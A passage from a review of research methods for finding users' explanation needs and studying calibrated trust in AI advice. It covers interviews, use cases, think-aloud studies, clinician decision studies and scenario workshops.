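Interviews yielded the most distinct needs per person, but this measure is unfair to the survey because answers repeat more as more people respond. Most of the gap remains when repeats are counted, with 2.5 needs per person from the survey and 16.3 from the interviews. However, the survey came close to the interviews in needs per hour of work, and it found far more needs in total. In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) also obtained only about two needs per person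 from an online survey.

Asking open questions before showing the list also seemed to help. Interviewees who saw the list later named 14.8 distinct needs each, against 11.7 for those who saw it immediately. But they had two rounds of questions and took longer, and the difference shrinks to 11.5 against 10.1 needs per hour. Klünder ran no significance tests, and each of these interview figures comes from only nine people.

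The small overlap between methods may matter more than their ranking. Of the 133 needs from the interviews, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group, even though 188 people answered the survey. A team that relies on one method could miss much of what another would find. The exact overlap depends on how finely the researchers divided the needs. One engineer sorted them, consulting a second in doubtful cases, and nobody measured how often two people would have agreed.

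The main limitation for understanding trust is that the software studied was a personnel program, which mostly stores and displays information. Its users may ask how to record a sick day or why a feature is missing, but these questions don't concern whether to follow advice. Doubts about AI advice often arise when a particular result looks odd, and nobody has shown that the same methods would find these doubts equally well.

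### Questions from written descriptions

Interviews and surveys about existing software come too late to influence its basic design. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, a preprint from November 2026, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) started from use cases instead, which takes less work. A use case is a written, step-by-step account of how a person and a system reach a goal, including what happens when something goes wrong. Software teams often write use cases before they have anything to show.

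Thirteen employees of a German company read twelve use cases and typed, beside the steps, what they wanted explained. Six of the use cases described Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids that the company had recently introduced. The other six described Microsoft Teams, which the employees already used every day. In 40 to 50 minutes each, the employees stated 153 needs for explanation, about 12 per person. Of these, 105 were about Envilio and 48 were about Teams, although the use cases for Teams had slightly more steps.

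At about 45 minutes per person, participants gave nearly 16 needs per hour, including repeats. On the same basis, Klünder's interviews in which people saw the categories from the start yielded 10.5. The comparison favours the use cases because it leaves out the time spent writing them. Still, it shows that a written description can prompt plenty of questions without an interviewer. The answers were also fairly clear, as two researchers who sorted them independently agreed on the category 76% of the time.

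It is unknown whether these questions would arise in real use, but Burgath and colleagues plan to investigate this. Both programs already existed, so some employees may have drawn on memory as well as the text. A use case for AI advice can include a step in which the system reports an error, but someone who reads "the system recommends a diagnosis" sees no actual diagnosis to doubt. The method therefore seems better suited to finding out what people don't understand about a process than when they would wrongly trust its result.

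### What the bank misses

The question bank began with questions that existing techniques could answer, so the questions it lacks tend to be ones that no technique answers. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) looked for such missing questions by listening to people use an AI system, without asking them about explanations. Twelve art historians thought aloud while searching museum collections with an image-search tool. For each remark that expressed a need, three researchers then tried to find a matching question in the bank.

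The team often struggled to decide which question fitted a remark. "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" frequently seemed to match the same one. Phrases such as "top rules" needed interpretation, and the team had to write a definition for every question before it could use the bank consistently. If two designers put the same remark into different categories, the ranking of categories changes, and so does the choice of explanations.

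Sipos and colleagues also found needs that the question bank did not cover, and added 11 questions. Some were about the interface, such as what a button does. Others were about which museum a picture came from, whether the system learned from the user's own searches, and who had made the system. The historians often asked this last question, which Sipos and colleagues connect with how reliable and responsible the makers seemed.

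Liao, Gruen and Miller had left general usability out of the question bank because the existing guidelines did not tell designers what to do about it. Sipos and colleagues object that users still have a need even when designers don't know how to meet it. They are right about collecting questions, since a team that discards the ones it can't answer won't find out what its system fails to explain. Groen, Deters and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that users want far more explained than the reasons for a system's behaviour.

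The bank's length is another difficulty. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, shortened it because participants would have needed too long to read and understand every question. The XAI Novice Question Bank is a later version for lay people. According to ML for Democracy's *New Publication! Presenting the XAI Novice Question Bank*, it draws on interviews about systems for employment prediction and health monitoring, and it covers a system's context and use as well as its data.

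The clearest example of a question missing from the question bank comes from fertility treatment. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) studied a public website that estimates the chance of a live birth over up to six cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Its statistical model is based on the records of 113,873 women treated in the UK between 1999 and 2008. The researchers analysed comments that 22 patients had left on the site and compared them with the bank.

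Apart from display problems, the most common theme was why the tool ignored something the patient thought important. One woman had severe endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The tool never asked about it, so she assumed that her chances were lower than the estimate and that she shouldn't rely on it. The site didn't tell her that the developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict live births. Another patient, in a lesbian relationship, pointed out that the question about time spent trying to conceive made no sense for her, because she had gone straight to IVF.

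A "why" explanation can't help either patient, because it describes only the features that the model uses. Sivaprasad and colleagues list four reasons why a feature may seem to be missing: the developers considered it and found that it made no difference, earlier research ruled it out, the training data include too few people like the patient, or the model contains nothing about the feature.

These reasons matter for calibration because they affect how much a patient should trust the estimate. If the developers tested a condition and found no effect, a patient who rejects the estimate because the model omits that condition may be trusting the tool too little. A patient is right to be cautious if the data include few people like her. Showing only the features in the model does not tell patients which of these cases applies to them.

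The researchers also surveyed 11 people with experience of IVF, and compared how well they thought they understood the tool's graph with their answers to test questions about it. Those who felt they understood it better tended to trust the tool more (correlation of 0.75) but to do slightly worse on the test (−0.4). With 11 people, the second figure could easily be due to chance. Still, the pattern is a reason not to judge an explanation by asking users whether it was clear.

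### Why stated needs mislead

People don't always want in practice what they ask for in an interview. This is an example of hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say about an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. The four pilots who expected to divert to Faro were wrong about what they would do, since almost everyone in the simulator chose Casablanca. Similarly, a nurse who says she would read a full account of the training data may not read it when she has it.

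Klünder describes a second problem, the "why-not mentality". People asked "Would you like an explanation of this?" tend to say yes because they see no downside. The drawbacks appear later, when they have to use the system. Klünder cites earlier research in which explanations made software less usable, caused stress and increased mental effort. In a series of studies by Andrea Bunt and colleagues, participants wanted an explanation in only about 7% of instances.

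The IVF survey shows how much the form of a question can affect the answers. None of the 11 people asked about the model's reasoning when they could write what they liked, but six selected it from a list based on the bank. Only one person brought up the model's accuracy unprompted, but eight chose performance or data from the list.

Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that lay people may struggle to put such concerns into technical terms. If so, the list helped them express a real need. The list may also have created the need by suggesting it. The survey can't show which happened, because nobody checked whether people who ticked an option would later read or use the explanation. Liao and colleagues advise teams with little access to users to have those users go through the question bank as a checklist, or to choose the questions themselves. Either approach saves time but makes it harder to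 know whether anyone wanted the answers.

Asking open questions first, as Klünder recommends, at least lets a team record which needs people raised themselves and which they chose from a list. Follow-up questions also help, because they can replace a bare "yes" with a reason the team can check, such as a clinician wanting to know a patient's risk factors to decide on treatment.

Researchers have also looked for methods that do not rely on what people say. *Explanations on Demand* (Deters, Droste et al., 2023) proposes a technique for finding people's actual need for explanations. Some of the same researchers later tried to detect this need from bodily signals, but Klünder reports that these signals do not yet predict it reliably.

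Adding a chart for every "yes" may also raise trust for the wrong reason. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the number of explanations can sway people who don't read them.

### The selection problem

Users with a real question may not find the answer even when the system can provide it. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that most interfaces leave users to work out which explanation they need.

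1. An AI model turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation technique takes a model and an input and produces an explanation. Different techniques may answer different questions. A user is uncertain about something specific at any given moment, so only some techniques can resolve that uncertainty.
2. Users express uncertainty in ordinary language. Conventional interfaces instead require someone to pick a technique, so someone has to translate the question into a choice.
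3. Designers can't assume that users have the skill to make this translation, so the choice is unreliable.

They conclude that users may pick an explanation that doesn't address what they wanted to know. In their notation, E is the set of available techniques and ω is the user's state of uncertainty, made up of the input, the output and the gap in the user's understanding. E\*(ω) is the set of techniques that would close the gap. If ê is the technique the user chooses, the selection problem occurs when

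ê ∉ E\*(ω)

Suppose a nurse wonders whether the triage tool has a record of a patient's new medication. She opens a chart of the features that most affected the ranking and doesn't see the medication. It may have had little effect on the ranking, or the tool may have no record of it. She could find out from a description of the tool's inputs, but she would have to know that she was asking an "input" question and not a "why" question.

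The argument is valid, but the evidence for its third stage is thin. Vlases and Morrison cite the existence of the Question Bank and the trouble Sipos and colleagues had telling its questions apart. That trouble arose when researchers sorted transcripts, which is a different task from choosing an explanation on a screen. Vlases and Morrison also cite a catalogue of ways explanations fail, but a well-chosen explanation can still fail because users misread it. An unreliable choice may be wrong often or hardly ever, and they call for studies to find out which.

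The second stage also doesn't distinguish between users who choose their own explanations and developers who choose for them, as happens in many products. Vlases and Morrison count the developer as a "user" for convenience, and note that developers understand the techniques but may not know what users want to ask. The question-driven process tries to find this out in advance. But it fixes the explanations for everyone, while the same clinician may want to know about the training data on the first day and about one strange prediction a month later.

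Vlases and Morrison propose that a language model match users' questions to explanation techniques during use. In their example, a clinician looking at a medical image types a question, and the model classifies it using question types such as those in the question bank, then calls one of four explanation programs. Users who know which technique they want can still choose it themselves. Vlases and Morrison describe a version that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they have not tested it with users, and they leave a comparison with an interface that lists the techniques to future work. Other researchers have run experiments on conversational explanations and on explanations phrased as questions, but these experiments do not test whether a language model picks the right technique.

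Such a test would have to include wrong advice. Even if a language model picked the explanation users wanted, they might still accept as many errors as before. It could also pick the wrong one, and users might not notice because they would no longer see the alternatives. Vlases and Morrison acknowledge that a user's typed question may describe the uncertainty badly, and suggest that the system could ask what the user is trying to achieve before it chooses.

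Some questions match none of a system's explanation techniques. For the woman with endometriosis, E\*(ω) would be empty if the system offered only explanations of the features in its model. A language model that had to choose one would still give her an explanation, and she might mistake it for an answer. To avoid this, the system would need to detect that none of its techniques fits, tell her so, and pass her question on to the developers.

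## Think-aloud studies of people working with AI advice

Think-aloud studies record what people say while they use an AI tool, so a researcher can hear them misread a figure or notice that they have stopped reading. In an interview, by contrast, people may forget what confused them or ask for explanations they would never read. The method comes from psychology, where K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon worked out when what people say aloud is good evidence of what they are thinking.

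### How a think-aloud study works

The first job is to find a task that people can do while talking. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) point out that doctors who voiced every possible diagnosis in front of patients would often frighten or confuse them. Researchers therefore give doctors written cases. The study then goes as follows:

1. The researcher asks participants to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without describing or explaining it to anyone.
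2. Participants practise on something simple, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads. Ericsson and Simon recommend this because people, especially students, are used to explaining themselves to a listener.
3. During the task the researcher says as little as possible. If a participant falls silent, a neutral reminder such as "keep talking" is enough.
4. The researcher records the session, transcribes it and splits the transcript into short segments.
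5. Coders label each segment from an agreed list. Ideally, two people code the same transcript separately and check how often they agree.

Coders need to know the different ways of doing the task. In the multiplication exercise, a participant working out 24 × 36 might mutter "one forty-four" and then "seven twenty". These are 24 × 6 and 24 × 30, so the participant is working digit by digit and will add the two to get 864. Someone who said "nine hundred" would probably be multiplying 25 by 36 before subtracting 36. For a triage tool, researchers would list the ways a nurse could reach a decision, such as reading the patient's notes before or after seeing the AI's ranking, and look for signs of each.

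Participants can also report their thoughts after the task. This leaves the task undisturbed but depends on memory. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) warn that after a series of similar problems, people remember little about how they solved each one. Their thinking also becomes more automatic with repetition, so they have less to report.

A cognitive walkthrough, unlike a think-aloud study, involves no users. Designers or usability specialists step through a task, asking whether a typical user would know what to do, notice the right control and understand the response. For the triage tool, they might ask whether a nurse would see the confidence figure. The method is quick and can catch a badly placed button, but the evaluators have to guess what the nurse would think and may not anticipate how she actually misreads the screen.

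### Skipped and misapplied explanations

In *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2020) used the think-aloud method to find out why explanations often fail to calibrate trust. Four doctors and 12 pharmacists from three UK hospitals each checked ten prescriptions for fictional patients. A mock-up of an AI tool recommended confirming or rejecting each prescription and gave an explanation.

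The study's research protocol, *Explainable recommendation*, lists the ten cases. Each of the five kinds of explanation (local, global, counterfactual, example-based and confidence) appeared once with a right recommendation and once with a wrong one. The prescriptions were for chemotherapy, and the patient profiles included age, blood counts and liver function. A cancer specialist helped make sure the cases were not trivial.

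The researchers told participants that they were studying how medical staff use AI tools. They revealed their interest in trust only afterwards, so that participants wouldn't pay unusual attention to the explanations. After the ten cases, they interviewed participants about what they had done.

The researchers classified 46% of the 160 interactions with explanations as "applying" the explanation. In the rest, participants either skipped the explanation or misapplied it. The researchers found five causes of each error.

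| Error | Cause | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Lack of curiosity | A participant didn't expect to learn anything new |
| Skipping | Obstacle to the task | A participant thought doctors and pharmacists were too busy to check every decision against an explanation |
| Skipping | Redundant information | A participant said that some of the factors were "just simple rules" that pharmacists already know |
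| Skipping | Apparent complexity | A participant ignored a long global explanation but read a short counterfactual one |
| Skipping | Lack of context | A counterfactual explanation imagined a different age for the patient, when the participant wanted something that staff could act on |
| Misapplying | Misinterpretation | A pharmacist saw that blood tests had a large influence and asked whether to judge prescriptions on blood tests alone |
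| Misapplying | Mistrust | A participant wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had checked the explanation |
| Misapplying | Confirmatory search | A pharmacist looked for examples that matched past experience |
| Misapplying | Rushed understanding | Two participants felt able to predict or describe how the AI worked, but couldn't answer detailed questions about it |
| Misapplying | Habit | A participant thought a new explanation was much like the previous one and lost interest |

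Naiseh and colleagues counted an error as systematic only if it happened with all five kinds of explanation and across the scenarios, so one badly designed chart is unlikely to have caused participants to skip or misapply the explanations.

However, some of these "errors" may be signs of good judgement. One participant asked which hospitals' data an explanation covered. The researchers classed this as mistrust, but it is a sensible question for anyone deciding how far to trust a tool. A pharmacist who skips a list of familiar rules may lose nothing. Skipping matters for calibration only if it leads to over-reliance or under-reliance. The study included 80 decisions with correct advice and 80 with incorrect advice, but Naiseh and colleagues don't report how often participants followed either kind. The 54% of interactions in which participants skipped or misapplied an explanation is therefore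 not a rate of over-reliance.

Nor does it tell us how often the same errors happen in hospitals, since the participants were few and the researchers had made the cases deliberately difficult. Small studies are much better at discovering errors than at measuring them. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of 16 participants makes it is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81, or 81%

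Researchers who observe 16 people would probably see a common mistake, but they couldn't estimate its rate precisely. If two of the 16 make the mistake, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. Researchers may also miss a rare mistake, even if it is the most dangerous one. If one user in 50 makes a mistake, there is only a 28% chance of seeing it among 16 people.

### From a remark to a design requirement

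One participant looking at a confidence explanation said that "44% certainty in a diagnosis is a good value". The tool was choosing between confirming and rejecting a prescription, so 44% certainty means its choice is more likely to be wrong than right.

The researchers coded the remark as a misinterpretation, a form of misapplying. They thought participants were relying on what they already knew to make sense of unfamiliar explanations, so they suggested that the tool introduce its explanations to new users, for example with video tutorials or answers to common questions. Support for training and learning later became one of their design principles, after sessions in which other practitioners sketched interfaces.

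The remark is good evidence that someone misread the figure, and the coding is hard to dispute. The design requirement is less certain. A tutorial might fix the problem, but so might a label saying "more likely wrong than right", or a tool that gives no recommendation when its confidence is this low. The think-aloud session gives no reason to prefer any of them. To choose, designers would have to build each one and count how often people accept wrong recommendations when using it.

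Other codes require more interpretation. Participants went silent in scenarios with very long explanations, and Naiseh and colleagues linked this to a lack of curiosity, but silence could also mean that someone is reading closely. The first author did most of the coding, and the others reviewed it in meetings. The paper reports no measure of agreement between independent coders.

### When clinicians accept part of the advice

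In the prescription study, participants could only accept or reject, but many medical decisions have more parts. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

The AI model learned from the records of 18,143 patients. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, picks from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses the one it estimates will reduce deaths most.

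Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients taken from real records. They had no AI advice for the first patient. For the second they saw a written recommendation, for the third they also saw a chart of the features that had most influenced the AI's description of the patient, and for the fourth they saw a ranking of alternative treatments. The researchers chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done.

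Clinicians' choices fully matched the AI's advice about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the advice. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with text alone, but the chart didn't appear to change how often they agreed with it. The higher ratings may not be due to the chart either, because the versions always came in the same order and clinicians may just have been getting used to the tool.

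To find out why the rate of agreement was flat, two researchers coded the transcripts and then grouped the clinicians by how they used the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI advice | No influence found | Changed fully to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore: decide alone | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate: choose which parts to follow | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider: follow all of it or none | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
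| Rely: always accept at least some part | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians who ignored the AI were usually already confident, and they mostly criticised its advice when they discussed it. The "consider" group deferred to the AI when they were unsure. The "rely" group often stressed that the AI was based on objective data.

Half of the clinicians negotiated. One agreed with a recommendation to give a vasopressor but wanted to start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. Another had planned to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids after seeing in the chart that few clinicians had restarted them. Negotiators were more willing to follow surprising advice when the patient seemed stable.

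Counting how often clinicians agreed with the AI shows little about how its advice influenced them. About 30 of the 72 decisions made with AI advice fully matched it, but the transcripts show clinicians fully changing their minds to match it in only 12. In many of the other matches, they had presumably reached the same decision on their own. In 15 decisions, the AI influenced only part of the treatment.

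Suppose the AI recommends starting both fluids and a vasopressor. Three clinicians might respond like this:

| What the clinician does | Full match? | Partial match? | What the AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives fluids, as already planned | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Gives fluids, and because of the advice plans a vasopressor in two hours if needed | No | Yes | The plan for later |
| Starts both because of the advice, but gives far more fluid | Yes | Yes | The choice of treatments, but not the dose |

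The first two clinicians look identical in the data, although only one paid attention to the AI. The third counts as agreeing completely because the study recorded only whether clinicians increased, decreased or did not change each treatment. A measure of whether people follow or reject advice could therefore miss the benefit of a design that helps them use the good parts of a recommendation.

Researchers could distinguish the first two clinicians by asking for an answer before showing the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues do, and also recording the plan for later. But calculating Schemmer and colleagues' ratios requires knowing which answer was right, and nobody knows that in sepsis. The study therefore can't show whether the negotiators' trust was well calibrated. Taking half of a recommendation may combine the best of human and machine judgement, or it may produce a treatment that neither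 would have chosen.

In the transcripts, clinicians also gave reasons for rejecting advice that had little to do with bias. The AI sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". It recommended so little because the model had divided past doses into groups of roughly equal size, and most four-hour periods had involved little fluid. Eleven clinicians also said they wanted to examine the patient, for example with ultrasound, before deciding. A team that knew only how often clinicians agreed with the AI might have added more explanations and missed the need to fix the doses.

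### Whether talking changes the decision

Think-aloud studies assume that people decide in much the same way when they are talking as when they are silent. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this assumption in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Plain thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (r = −.03, where 0 means no relationship), but asking people to describe or explain their thinking improved it. People tended to take longer with either kind of talking.

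Ericsson and Simon predicted this difference in 1980. People who think aloud put into words what they are already attending to, but people who have to give reasons may need to search for information they would otherwise have ignored. Ericsson and Simon give the example of drivers who have to report every hazard they see, and so have the extra task of checking whether each thing they notice counts as a hazard.

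Researchers who ask for reasons during a study of AI advice may change the behaviour they want to observe. Suppose a researcher asks a nurse "Why did you accept that ranking?" after every patient. She has to look for a reason, and may find she doesn't have a good one. By the fifth patient she may be looking for reasons before she decides. If she does, the question slows her acceptance of the AI's advice, and the study will find less over-reliance than there is on the ward.

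Giving reasons can also make judgements worse. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students who analysed why they liked or disliked different jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who just rated the jams.

Many think-aloud studies in industry are probably a poor way to learn how people behave when nobody is questioning them. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, an international survey of people who design and test user interfaces, found that most of them question participants during sessions, ask for particular kinds of comment and don't hold practice sessions. All three practices depart from Ericsson and Simon's procedure, though they may be a good way to find problems quickly.

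Naiseh and colleagues largely avoided the problem by interviewing people only after they had made their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't avoid it entirely, because they asked clinicians after each patient to rate how useful the AI had been and how it had affected their confidence. Giving these ratings may have made the clinicians think harder about the AI's advice on the next patient.

Even plain thinking aloud may distort the results of trust studies. The meta-analysis looked at how well people did a task, not at how much advice they accepted. If talking made people warier of right and wrong advice alike, their scores might not change. Thinking aloud also takes extra time, which may make people rely on AI less than they normally would. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave an AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

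### Reasons people cannot report

People may also be wrong about why they did something. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Ericsson and Simon summarise the work as showing that people explaining their own behaviour were no better than observers at identifying its cause.

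Ericsson and Simon argue that inaccurate verbal reports come from asking people about things they never attended to, so that they have to infer an answer instead of remembering it. They also treat specific reports as better evidence than general ones. Someone who says "yes" when asked whether they broke a problem into smaller goals might be guessing, but that is much less likely if they describe the actual goals and these fit the way they solved the problem.

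By this standard, the evidence in the prescription study is uneven. The participant who called 44% a good value was stating how they read the figure. The participant who attributed skipping to a lack of interest was explaining past behaviour, and might have been tired or confused instead. The claim that doctors are too busy for explanations was a prediction about hospitals in general. Designers should give more weight to the misreading of the 44% figure than to the other two comments.

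Anchoring is especially hard to detect from what people say, because they are usually unaware of it. In three of the 21 decisions by clinicians who ignored the AI, the clinicians never mentioned its advice. The advice probably played no conscious part in those decisions, but it may have influenced the clinicians without their knowing. To detect such an influence, researchers need to compare decisions about the same patients with and without the advice.

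### Problems found by inspecting use cases

Think-aloud sessions also miss problems that experts can find without users. Burgath and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Kasper Hornbæk and colleagues compared experts' predictions with the results of a think-aloud test. The usability experts, who had no connection to the software, read its use cases and used a set of guidelines to predict what would go wrong.

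| Found by | Share of all problem types |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 24% |
| Think-aloud test only | 34% |
| Inspection of use cases only | 42% |

The inspection found 66% of the problem types and the think-aloud test 58%, but this doesn't show that inspection is the better method, because its findings were predictions. Some of the 42% that the test did not find may be real problems that its participants happened not to meet, while others may never trouble anyone. The experts also said that it took a lot of imagination to picture a system from its use cases.

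The small overlap is a good reason to use both methods. An expert who reads that "the system shows its confidence" could ask what happens when confidence is low, but would be unlikely to predict that a medical professional would be happy with 44%. The comparison covered usability problems in general, so the figures could be quite different for errors in judging AI advice.

### Studies of language models

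Advice from a language model is harder to study than a recommendation to confirm or reject a prescription, because one answer can contain many claims and users can ask follow-up questions. Researchers can collect many of these conversations without asking anyone to think aloud. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that researchers can see from the records what users say next but learn little about what they believe or later decide.

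*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), in which 77 people answered quiz questions, summarised articles and planned trips with a model. The researchers had inserted plausible false information into the model. People who over-relied on it often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial step of understanding the task. Some hesitated over false information but then accepted it.

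One of those people may have doubted the claim but not bothered to check it, in which case a link to a source could help. Another may have checked it against the model's own explanation and been convinced, in which case more explanation would make things worse. Thinking aloud could distinguish these cases, though it might also prompt the first person to check.

Experiments are still necessary to find out how often people accept wrong answers and what reduces this, because a think-aloud study of a dozen or two people cannot establish either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to a model's reliability when they learned the correct answers, but showed no significant adjustment when they didn't. Reliance fell to a level not significantly above chance (21%) only when people were already very confident in their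 own answer and feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful.

Think-aloud studies and experiments work well in sequence. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Their comments suggested that explanations, sources and contradictions within an explanation all affected whether they relied on an answer. The researchers then varied these features in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contradicted themselves.

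## Scenarios written or worked through with users

Unlike think-aloud sessions, scenarios don't require a working tool or mock-up. Designers can write a story about someone using the planned tool, ask users to correct and extend it, and look for points where people would trust the tool too much or too little. The story can include failures that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage, but it is limited by being hypothetical.

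### What a scenario contains

A scenario for studying trust needs a person, a goal, a setting, a sequence of events and a point where the AI may fail. "A nurse uses the triage tool" has too little detail, while "Ana, alone at the desk on a Friday night, has to choose which patient the only free doctor sees next" starts to supply the goal and setting. Such details matter because the same nurse may check the tool's ranking on a quiet morning but accept it without checking it at the end of a long shift. The use cases that Burgath and colleagues gave to employees leave out these details.

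*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces scenario writing to military planning and policy analysis in the 1950s. It distinguishes scenarios about what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a chosen goal. Work on trust mostly needs scenarios about what can happen, which identify possible errors but not how often they occur.

*EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, describes how scenarios came to be used in explainable AI. In *Explainability Scenarios* (2019), Christine Wolf proposed writing a narrative of what people would experience once a system was in use, and using it to guide the design. Designers can use the narrative for some of the purposes of a prototype without building anything.

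In *Scenario-Based Requirements Elicitation for User-Centric Explainable AI*, Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues (2020) developed scenarios with banking fraud experts who review suspicious cases and were about to start working with AI models. They used the scenarios to identify what explanations the experts would need, then compared the scenarios with published research on fraud detection to see whether they would apply elsewhere. This comparison can show that the scenarios are typical, but it doesn't test whether the resulting explanations would help an investigator spot a false alarm.

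Scenarios can also prompt the kinds of questions described earlier. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), researchers showed people a scenario, a fictional user, and an illustrated prototype, then collected their questions about AI that writes code. People asked many useful questions even though the technology was new to them.

### Writing a scenario step by step

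Researchers run these sessions in different ways. The steps below suit the aim of calibrating trust.

1. Choose a decision that the AI could influence.
2. Write the ordinary course of events with the people who do the work.
3. Insert a correct AI output in one version and an incorrect one in another.
4. Stop the story there and ask what the person would believe and do.
5. Name the bias, if there is one.
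6. Revise the interface.
7. Replay both versions with the new interface.

In this invented example, four nurses and a designer work on the triage tool. They choose to focus on the decision about which patient the doctor sees next, and write one page of events.

| Time | Version A: the ranking is right | Version B: the ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 19:40 | Eight patients are waiting, one doctor is free, and Ana is alone at the desk | The same |
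| 19:42 | Joan, 71, arrives with a sore side after a fall. Her pulse and blood pressure are normal, and her notes list no medicines | The same, but her notes list a beta blocker, a heart drug |
| 19:45 | The tool ranks Joan sixth, with "90% confidence" | The same |
| 19:46 | Ana decides whom the doctor sees next | The same |
| 20:30 | A doctor finds that Joan has bruised ribs | A doctor finds that Joan is bleeding internally |

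Bleeding usually makes the heart beat faster, but a beta blocker can prevent this. The tool uses Joan's pulse but not her medicines, so it gives her the same rank in both versions. A nurse is much more likely than a software designer to think of this failure, which is a good reason for them to write the scenario together.

The designer stops the story at 19:46. Three of the four nurses say that Ana would leave Joan in sixth place in both versions. To find out whether this is automation bias, the designer first asks what Ana would have done without the tool. If she would have read the notes and noticed the drug, the ranking has replaced that check, and automation bias is a fair name for the error. If she would have missed the drug anyway, the tool didn't cause the error. She may also have read the notes but assumed that the tool had taken the drug into account, in which case she has a false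 belief about the tool.

These causes call for different changes. Hiding the ranking until Ana has entered her own might restore the missing check, but it wouldn't correct a false belief about what the tool considers. If the nurses say they had assumed the tool read the notes, the group adds the words "Medicines not considered" beside the ranking, with a list of Joan's medicines underneath.

In the replay, Ana should move Joan up in version B and leave her sixth in version A. If the nurses say she would move Joan up in both, the new wording has only made her warier. Because the nurses now know what to look for, the replay can reveal a bad revision but can't confirm that a good one works. To confirm that, the designer needs other nurses and unfamiliar cases.

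Many scenarios include only one version of an interaction. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) describes David, who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant reminds him that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. The paper warns that such a fluent, personal answer may encourage over-trust without helping him check it. A designer could explore this risk by writing a second version in which the assistant gives the same reason for recommending a park that is closed.

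### Mapping biases at CHI 2026

Researchers have also used scenarios to discuss biases among themselves. On 13 April 2026, Pareek and colleagues ran a 90-minute workshop on cognitive biases and trust at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in Barcelona. They planned for 25 to 35 participants, mainly researchers who had submitted short papers.

The programme opened with "Bias Bingo", in which participants match cards describing people's interactions with AI to biases such as confirmation bias. Small groups then had 20 minutes to work on fictional scenarios, such as a doctor using a decision tool or a person talking to a chatbot. For each scenario, they were to mark which biases might apply, where in the interaction they would arise, and how they could cause too much or too little trust.

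CHI's *Workshop Schedule* sorts the biases into four clusters, taken from a popular guide by Buster Benson: "Too Much Information", "Not Enough Meaning", "Need to Act Fast" and "Memory Limitations". The clusters help people think of possible biases, but they are too broad to help them choose a remedy. Ana's decision could go under "Need to Act Fast" or "Too Much Information", and neither label shows whether she skipped a check or misunderstood the tool. People who arrive with a list of biases may also see a bias where the real cause is missing information.

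In the next half hour, new groups proposed interface changes, such as delays and confidence cues, and noted how each might reduce users' autonomy. In the last activity, participants set a research agenda, which included better ways to study biases that people don't notice in themselves. The workshop did not test calibration. Nobody counted responses to right and wrong advice, and the participants were experts on trust, not the doctors or chatbot users in the scenarios.

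In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, a paper for the workshop, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people often trust chatbots because of how designers shape the interaction, not because the chatbots have proved trustworthy. This suggests that scenarios should cover more than the accuracy of the advice. For example, a scenario writer could keep the advice the same and change only the chatbot's tone.

*Design for Calibrated Trust in AI*, by Diefenbach, Ullrich and colleagues, describes a workshop planned for NordiCHI, another 2026 conference. The workshop starts with failures instead of fictional stories. Participants collect examples of AI use going wrong and trace each to a false belief about AI, such as that eloquent answers come from deep knowledge. They then prototype a design that would correct the belief. This method relies less on imagination, but people will tend to bring the failures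 they remember best.

### A diabetes risk tool

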